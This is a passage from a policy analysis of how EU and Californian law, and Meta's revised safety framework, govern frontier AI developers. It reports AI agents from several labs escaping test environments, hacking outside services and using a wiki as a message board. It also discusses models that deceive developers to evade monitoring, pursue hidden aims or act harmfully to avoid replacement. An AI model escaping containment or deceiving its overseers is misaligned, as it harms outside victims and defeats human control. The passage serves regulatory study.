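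Both of his reasons are compatible with believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. A developer very worried about misalignment could dislike unclear duties, or think that staff surveys about risk culture waste its safety team's time. The refusal alone therefore does not show that Meta's leaders are sceptical. Zuckerberg's later claim that commercial incentives are enough to get safety right is better evidence that they are.

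### What refusal changed

Refusal in the cost model meant disobeying the law, but Meta refused only one way of showing that it complies. It must still notify the Commission within two weeks of one of its AI models crossing the computing threshold, and all the duties in Article 55 then apply.

Meta has to prove compliance by other means. In its FAQ, the Commission tells companies that have not signed the Code to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code's measures. The Code thus remains the standard for comparison even for a developer that rejected it. CSET considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, and the AI Office is unlikely to accept much less from Meta without a good explanation.

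According to the same FAQ, companies outside the Code may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about their methods. If the AI Office does make more requests, complying only on paper becomes riskier outside the Code than inside it. If it does not, staying out is less burdensome for a developer that doubts the value of the work, because it avoids both the scrutiny and the Code's more precise promises.

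Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these has happened to Meta. The AI Office does not have to announce a request for information, and the Act requires it to keep what developers hand over confidential. A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that the Office had not scrutinized Meta.

A 2026 incident illustrates one difference between signing and not signing. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, hacked an outside service during testing, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, which blames a testing vendor for leaving its test environments online with the safeguards off. If this counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory would have had to make a first report within five days and later send the AI Office an analysis of the root cause, whereas Meta's only deadline was to report without undue delay.

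### The size of the fine

The largest fine the Commission can impose on Meta is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*. (The alternative maximum of €15 million applies only when it is higher.) Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so for a fine imposed in 2026 the limit is

0.03 × $201 billion ≈ $6.0 billion.

Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was about $72 billion, mostly for data centres and their computers. Not all of that hardware is used for AI models, but capital expenditure is the closest public figure for what the company spends on AI. The maximum fine is about 8% of that total, or one month's spending.

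The maximum fine, about $6 billion for Meta, is large compared with the cost of testing. If Meta's leaders saw a 5% chance that the AI Office would catch them running sham evaluations, the expected fine would be $300 million, enough to pay 300 evaluators a million dollars each. However, the Commission must keep fines proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, and it may well fine Meta far less than the maximum. At a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would be only $30 million, and a developer that saw no value in serious evaluations could save money by faking them.

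Neither amount would persuade such a developer to shelve a model it expected to earn a billion dollars. Losing the European market for that model might, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows the Commission to block a model as an urgent interim measure.

### Withholding models from Europe

A developer can also avoid European duties by leaving the EU market, and Meta had done this in a limited way before the Code existed. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because it found the regulatory environment there unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal versions. They could still use the text-only versions, and Europeans could still use products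 that companies elsewhere had built on the multimodal ones.

The AI Act was probably not the main reason Meta withheld the model from the EU, since the Act's duties on models were still a year away. Meta's immediate dispute was about privacy. In June 2024 the Irish data protection authority had asked it to pause plans to train AI on European users' posts. The episode is still a fair example of what happens when a developer withdraws from Europe. European companies lost a free model, and Meta did no additional safety work as a result. The risk hardly changed, because anybody outside the EU could download and run the model.

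Meta evidently wanted the European market enough to release its AI products there despite disliking the rules. Its AI assistant reached 41 European countries in 2025 with fewer functions than elsewhere, after a delay the company blamed on Europe's "complex regulatory system", according to Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*. In November, four months after Kaplan's post, Meta launched a new AI app across Europe, as it announced in *Bringing Vibes to Europe* (2025).

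### The limits of the open-source exemption

Releasing a model openly would not have freed Meta from the rules either. The Act's open-source exemption leaves the copyright and training-data duties in place and does not cover systemic-risk models. Llama would have had trouble qualifying anyway. As The Next Web explains, a licence with a user threshold does not count as open, and Llama's requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

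The largest version of Llama 3.1 is also above the computing threshold. Meta says training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. But Meta released it in July 2024, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

Meta has since moved away from open models. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as a closed alternative to the Llama series. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2 but has not decided whether to do the same for version 1.3.

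### Muse Spark on the European market

Muse Spark came out after the duties began, so it has no transition period. Meta has published one of the documents the Act requires for the model, a form titled *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Meta answers "No" to the form's question about whether it has signed the Code.

The form gives 4/8/26 as the date on which Meta placed the model on the EU market. This must mean 8 April, because the form also gives its last update as 7/8/26, which cannot be 7 August in a file dated 21 July. Meta unveiled Muse Spark on 8 April (Fortune, 2026), but ordinary Europeans probably could not use it that day. According to Notebookcheck, the rollout started in the United States, and other countries were to follow in the following weeks. Meta may have entered the American launch date, or it may have counted early access for a European business partner. Either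 way, by filing the form it accepted that Muse Spark is on the European market and that the Act's basic duties apply to it.

The additional duties for systemic-risk models are less certain. Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide data, for each of text, images and video, and audio. Training takes roughly six operations per token for every parameter (adjustable number) that the model uses to process it. With 30 trillion tokens, a single pass through the data would reach the threshold at

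10^25 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 56 billion parameters.

Many leading models are probably larger than this, but Meta has not published Muse Spark's size. The Commission could also designate the model based on its capabilities, regardless of the calculation.

Many of Meta's answers on the form give little detail. It uses the same sentence to describe its text, images and audio. When asked to list the most relevant websites its crawlers visited and to explain how it respects copyright owners who opt out, Meta refers the reader to the same help page for web developers. It also reports collecting training data up to June 2026, two months after the release date it gives, so the form probably covers a later, unnamed version of the model.

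This is close to compliance in name only. Meta completed the form, but a publisher could learn almost nothing from it about whether Meta had used the publisher's website. But the form covers copyright and data, and a company that is careless about those can still be careful about safety. Meta's reports to the AI Office on evaluations and risks, if it has to file any, are confidential and may be much more thorough.

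Meta publicly describes some of its safety work and has its own safety framework. When it released Muse Spark 1.3, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, cited extensive safety testing and said that the model asks for confirmation before irreversible actions. Customers want that feature, so Meta has a commercial reason to build it regardless of the law. The AI Office is much better placed than the public to find out whether Meta also searched the model for hidden deception.

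## The first year of EU enforcement

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish a breach until 2 August 2026. During that year, a developer could ignore the duties at almost no legal risk, so the sanction S in the cost model was close to zero. Comparing developers' behavior before and after August 2026 gives some idea of what enforcement adds to an existing duty. The comparison is rough because developers had also had more time to prepare by the later period.

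The AI Office spent the first year holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice". Drawing on experience representing developers, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision in this period was "very cooperative".

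### Powers and staff

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sorts the Commission's new powers by article of the Act.

| Article | Power | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Copyright questions to more than 30 companies; safety questions to some of the most advanced developers |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
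| 93 | Order a developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of turnover | None |

Some outside testing happens without an order. By June Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, and by 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The Commission can also fine a developer that gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer to an information request, which makes it riskier to comply only on paper. A developer that ran a superficial evaluation has to describe it when the AI Office asks, and an honest answer will reveal its weaknesses. If the developer exaggerates instead, it commits a second offence, which is easier to prove because the Commission can compare the answer with the developer's own records rather than argue about what counts as state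 of the art.

Even in a clear case, a fine will probably take many months, because the procedure gives developers several chances to comply. If a developer ignores a first request, the Commission has to send another before it can impose a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Before it orders corrective measures, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission tests models and runs proceedings that may end in a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists independent experts, access to the file and written replies to preliminary findings among its subjects.

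In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández had put the safety team at 40 in June, so it seems not to have grown as the new powers approached. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

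That is a small staff for the work. The copyright questions alone went to about as many companies as the compliance team has members, and staff have to judge whether each answer is true. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She also expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

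Sixty independent experts advise the AI Office through a Scientific Panel, and the Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel could be most useful at a developer whose leaders doubt the risks of AI, where engineers may know that an evaluation was a formality.

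The Commission also has a political reason to be cautious with American companies. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

### Summaries of training data

The best figures on the effect of enforcement concern the duty to publish a summary of training content on the AI Office's template, as Meta did for Muse Spark. Anyone can count these summaries, whereas safety reports are confidential. Publishing a summary is not an alignment practice, however, because a developer could complete the template perfectly without ever testing a model for deception.

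In the first months, some of the largest developers published nothing that followed the template. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google and Mistral had released new models by early December 2025. All three had signed the Code of Practice, which expressly committed them to publishing the summary. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found only a few sentences on training data in each company's documentation.

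The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, then searched more widely. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that the researchers first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and in January 2026 found none. They found four from smaller teams and from Hugging Face, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the template but had a different title. The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that the number of providers with a summary was still four in late March, all of them with small or open-source models.

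The lab grades a summary against 242 criteria, such as whether the developer gives contact details. An evaluator scores each criterion 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient, then multiplies the score by a weight, so that details about data sources count for more than optional remarks. Criteria that do not apply to the model are not counted, and a second researcher checks the result. The scores are used to give two letter grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people such as copyright holders can find the document, understand it and act on it). In January the Swiss model Apertus scored 93% for transparency and Microsoft's document scored 33%. The researchers cannot inspect the training data, so a well-presented but false summary could still score well.

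By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries, including some from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and thought that about 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

Most of these summaries contain little useful detail. By the later tally, the lab had graded 64 of them. It gave 46 some form of C for transparency and 52 a C or a D for usefulness. The template includes a question about which websites developers crawled, but as of August the lab had not found any developer that named them. Most developers that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did not say which version they had used. The lab accused most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out of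 actual compliance obligations".

The counts are hard to compare because the four in March were providers, while the 39 and the 80 are summaries, and one provider may publish many. The lab also kept searching, so the later count may include summaries it had missed earlier. Summaries are so hard to find that the lab asked the AI Office for a central portal in its *Recommendations* (2026). The 2027 deadline for older models also applies to their summaries, as Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template* explains, and the lab left these models out when it counted missing summaries in August. Of all summaries counted as found or missing, the lab had found about two thirds both times (39 of 59 in August and 80 of 126 later). These shares are approximate because one summary can cover several models and the 80 include summaries for old Microsoft models that are not due until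 2027.

Better searching does not easily explain the change at the large developers, because the lab had looked for their summaries first. These developers may have needed time, since the template came out only nine days before the duty began. But much smaller teams had published summaries by January, and in March Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, suspected the large developers of exploiting the Commission's lack of powers. Small teams do have less to lose from publishing, though, especially if they use open datasets. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and a detailed list of crawled websites would help future plaintiffs.

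The cost model predicts this pattern. The large developers refused while there was no penalty for refusing. Once the Commission could punish refusal, they took the next easiest option and published documents with little in them. Some Chinese developers followed later. In early August the lab could find a summary from only one of them, MiniMax, but the later tally also includes summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. In the meantime, the Commission had written to developers that had not published a summary, which may have prompted these three to do so.

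Leaders' views on AI risk made little visible difference. Seven of Anthropic's eight graded summaries got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, as did all three of Meta's. Mistral's five were slightly more useful. Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied against any duties on models, got an A+ for transparency. The lab lists six Anthropic models and fourteen Google models without a summary, and none from Meta.

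This is unsurprising, because even a developer that fears a catastrophe gains nothing from a training summary. Every large developer sees the summary as work without benefit, just as a developer skeptical of the risk sees the alignment practices the law requires. If skeptics treat their safety duties the same way, the AI Office should expect their reports to follow the required form and reveal little. It would at least have experts reading those reports and the power to ask for more.

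### Agents that left their test environments

The safety duties were first tested by breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The companies' agents had left test environments and entered outside systems. Such escapes bear directly on loss of control, a risk that both companies had to assess as signatories of the Code.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. These questions are about alignment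 practice or close to it, and developers have to answer them even if their leaders don't believe loss of control is a real risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic were probably not among the first recipients. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as writing on 1 September that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations.

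More incidents came to light that month. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. On 11 September researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when it was filed. The date matters because Article 55 requires a report without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks. Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

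The AI Office then put formal questions to both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission had asked the most advanced developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape.

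By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that they could start that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. It had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. Four months of enforcement had produced questions and a threat of recalls, and most of the period that Touzet thought would set the tone was over.

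### Whether the Act covers testing

The investigations could fail because the agents escaped during tests. Article 2 of the Act excludes any "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market, so the lawyers Constantin cites think the Act does not cover these cases.

According to Stanciuc, however, people familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The wording of Article 55 gives them some support. It requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would add little. The companies' lawyers could reply that the word still covers further work on a model that is already on sale.

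The exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but this exception probably does not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Another company's computer system is certainly part of the real world, but neither company intended its agents to be there.

Some of the dispute may depend on facts that only the companies and the AI Office know. If an agent ran on a model that its developer already sold in Europe, the exemption does not apply, by its own wording. If the model was unreleased, the Commission needs the argument from Article 55. A company could also argue that the Commission may not punish what happened in July, when the duties applied but the power to fine did not. The Commission would have a stronger case if the same weaknesses in testing continued after 2 August.

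The outcome matters for risk-skeptical developers too, because even LeCun and Mensch should accept a duty to contain agents. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not impose that duty on developers until they release a model. But a new model could first get out of control before release, when evaluators test it with few safeguards. A rule that applied only after release would miss that period at every developer, and a developer that doubted the risk would have less reason of its own to be careful.

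### Why the first cases concern developers that accept the risk

The order of the cases looks odd. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code and say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a binding rule is less necessary for them than for developers whose leaders do not believe this. Meta refused to sign, and the Commission had told companies outside the Code that they might face more requests for information.

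The incidents explain most of the Commission's choices about which companies to approach. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed breaches that had outside victims, and any regulator would start with those. The August requests also fit what the Commission had promised, because they went to companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office, had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. The Commission approached the two companies that were already cooperating only later, when their voluntary answers proved inadequate.

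Doubters may also face less scrutiny than the Commission promised. A Meta model broke into an outside service during a test that same summer, yet the investigations reported in December concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits poorly with the view that enforcement simply follows incidents. It is weak evidence of leniency, though, because the AI Office may have sent Meta the same questions in private. Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked in August whether the Commission had contacted them, but neither did OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

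Even if incidents fully explain the choice, enforcement that depends on them favours developers that do not look for them. A developer that expects its agents to stay contained has little reason to record everything they do, so it will discover and report fewer escapes. Failing to report a serious incident is illegal, but the AI Office can learn of an unreported incident only from somebody else. Sometimes it will, as when researchers made the RubyGems attack public. It is much less likely to hear of an agent that tried to escape and failed, or that deceived its testers without harming anyone outside the company.

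Touzet told Soares that regulators should not ignore loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. Regulators can ask a developer about containment and outside evaluation before anything has gone wrong. These questions would do the most good at developers that have reported no incidents and whose leaders expect none.

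## California's disclosure law and the safety frameworks of Meta and xAI

California's SB 53 is lighter than the EU's law. It requires AI developers to write and disclose safety plans, but it creates no regulator comparable to the EU's AI Office. Three months after the law took effect on 1 January 2026, Meta, whose chief executive thinks commercial incentives are enough to get safety right, rewrote its safety framework in language that often matches the statute.

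### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. This ban mattered most, because the state could have challenged a release in court even if the developer had fully followed its own safety plan.

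Eight members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In the part of his veto message quoted in a later California State Assembly bill analysis, he agreed that developers need safety protocols and that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable", but he wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

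Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims.

Wiener drew on this advice for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law relies more on trust than on verification, requiring neither an outside audit nor a means of shutting a model down. According to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed. Lawmakers also removed a provision in earlier drafts that allowed the law's definitions to be updated by regulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

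### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, according to the statute's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These subjects include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the developer's safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

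A developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no standard for the quality of that approach. For example, a developer could probably satisfy the clause on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses any.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control, but sets a high threshold. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

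Because the law covers only "foreseeable" risks, leaders who consider such an escape science fiction can write in good faith that they foresee no material risk of it. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A court could still find the leaders' view unreasonable, and that would be easier to argue after the incidents of 2026.

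Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. All but one kind of reportable incident involve harm that has already happened, such as an injury that follows the theft of a model or a loss of control. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

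A large developer also has to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential, but the developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them.

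The law protects employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. Other staff must rely on California's older whistleblower law. This limit weakens the law most at a developer that doubts the risk, since it is likely to give fewer people those responsibilities.

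The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Meta's maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is about 6,000 times as large. In the cost model, a developer complies fully only if the extra cost, C − c, is less than qS. Even if the attorney general caught every violation (q = 1), a $1 million penalty would justify less than $1 million in extra spending, which does not buy much serious testing. Penalties for multiple violations can add up, but most of the pressure to comply has to come from publicity and from employees who can point to a written promise.

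### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. At that level, its framework calls for measures against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant these measures only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

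Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the allegation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a developer to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The case also shows a weakness the law shares with the Code of Practice: a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a developer that sees no value in safeguards has an incentive to promise only "appropriate" ones.

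The summer's break-ins showed how little the reporting duty covers. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that the agents may have deceived OpenAI in a test not designed to provoke deception, but that it is hard to argue that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They object that officials often need a report before they can judge the risk. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models either.

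Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack, but no penalty under the law is publicly known. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*). Congress could still override the state's law.

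### How Meta rewrote its framework

Meta published its first framework in February 2025 and replaced it on 7 April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which ends with a change log listing the main differences.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main test for high or critical risk | Model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Model could "substantially contribute to" one |
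| Response to critical risk | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Models covered | Those more capable than the most advanced existing models | Those with high capabilities in a risk area, or trained with at least 10^26 operations |

Meta also made its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk responsible for safety decisions. It promised to protect staff who report breaches of the framework and to produce a "preparedness report" for each major release, with the test results and the reasons for the decision.

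The new test for high or critical risk is stricter. A model "uniquely enables" an attack if it is an essential controlling factor and "substantially contributes" if it is a material one. If a model does half the work of a cyberattack that skilled criminals could have completed without it, it is a material factor but not an essential one, so only the new wording covers it. However, Meta kept the old wording for some models. A model whose development poses no such danger becomes critical only if releasing it would "uniquely enable" an attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

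The new responses are weaker than the old ones, but by less than their labels suggest. The 2025 version already allowed Meta to resume work on a critical model after making it less dangerous, and to release a high-risk model after safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. The 2026 version keeps the same condition for release. The main loss is the clear default that engineers stop developing a critical model while its risk is unresolved. Meta now allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels", which it defines itself. The security measures for critical models apply only as far as they are "commercially practicable", a limit that does not appear in the measures for high-risk models.

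Several of the additions closely follow SB 53.

| Subject | SB 53 | Meta's framework, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | At least 10^26 "integer or floating point operations" |
| Dangers staff may report | "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" | The same ten words |
| Updates to the person reporting | Monthly | "Regular" |
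| Summaries of risk from internal use | To the Office of Emergency Services, on a fixed schedule | To "relevant authorities", "as appropriate" |
| Report on a new model | On or before release | "In a timely manner in connection with the deployment" |
| Changes to the framework | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Publish a "timely update" with a justification |

Meta's framework covers the same subjects as SB 53 but replaces the law's deadlines with looser phrases. Meta must still meet the statutory deadlines, but the looser wording avoids a second breach if it misses one. SB 53 also penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework, and a promise of only "regular" updates is hard to break. Meta's lawyers may simply have wanted one document that would work in several jurisdictions.

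SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but not to stop work or withhold a model, so Meta could soften its framework by dropping the word "Stop" without breaking the law. Meta did have to publish a justification for the change if the law applied to its framework at the time. Meta writes that its change log records such justifications. The log has a description of each revision but no reason for this one.

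### Why Meta rewrote it

The similar wording is good evidence that SB 53 influenced Meta's new framework. Customers do not care whether Meta sends summaries of its internal tests to the authorities, and Meta had no obvious commercial reason to borrow California's definition of a reportable danger. But the law does not explain everything in the framework.

European rules also influenced Meta's framework. Meta defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems, which is close to the definition in the EU's Code of Practice. It promises to update the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been "materially undermined". The Code sets almost the same conditions for a review. Meta had refused to sign the Code nine months earlier, but it still had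 to show the AI Office that it met its duties under the AI Act, and borrowing the Code's terms makes that easier.

New leadership probably influenced Meta's choice of tests. Alexandr Wang became the company's chief AI officer in mid-2025 after running Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. Scale had helped create MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure to lie contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Meta's new framework uses MASK in its section on loss of control, although no law mentions the test.

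Meta's own explanation is that its models had become more capable. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) mentions no legislation and states that "advanced models require an advanced approach to safety". This explanation is plausible, since Meta's tests could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. Meta was also catching up with its rivals. OpenAI had already published a "Preparedness Framework" and a "Model Spec", a document describing how its models should behave, and Meta adopted both terms.

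The timing of Meta's rewrite fits a model launch better than a legal deadline. If SB 53 alone had driven the rewrite, Meta should have finished by 1 January, as Anthropic did with the compliance framework it published in December 2025. Meta published its new version more than three months after the deadline and one day before it launched Muse Spark.

Meta may not have been breaking the law in the meantime. The largest model it had described by then, Llama 4 Behemoth, uses 288 billion parameters for each token, and Meta trained its Llama 4 models on about 30 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives

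6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations,

about half the Californian threshold. But the law also applies once a developer starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, and Meta has not published the figure for Muse Spark. If Meta was covered in January, a framework without a section on loss of control was probably inadequate. With a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, waiting for the launch would have cost little.

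The launch therefore most likely set the date, while the statute and the Code supplied much of the wording. The reason Meta added loss of control is much less clear, because California's law, the Code, rivals' frameworks and Wang's team could each have led it to do so.

### What Meta tested

Meta changed its safety work as well as publishing a new document. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, the model card gave a brief account of its safety tests. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* runs to more than 150 pages and includes tests for loss of control and findings from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. SB 53 requires only summaries, so Meta did considerably more than it had to.

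Meta may have published the report late. It launched Muse Spark on 8 April and wrote that day as if the report were already available, but the report is dated 28 April. That may be the date of a revised version. If the report first appeared on 28 April, and if Muse Spark is above the threshold, Meta missed the statutory deadline by 20 days, although its blog post had already summarised some of the findings.

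Meta rated Muse Spark's risk of loss of control "moderate or lower", mainly because the model was not capable enough to be dangerous. It could not do the long, creative research that might speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to test it. On MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions, it scored 15.8. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0, though perhaps partly because it remembered winning solutions. Muse Spark also struggled to pursue a hidden aim without doing its assigned task noticeably worse. This argument is reasonable for a weak model, but it will stop applying as Meta's models improve.

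For more capable models, the framework gives example thresholds on two tests of behaviour. A model should score at least 40% on MASK, where a higher score means it is more honest. It should also score at most 50% on a test of agentic misalignment, which measures how often a model acts harmfully in fictional situations, for example to avoid being replaced.

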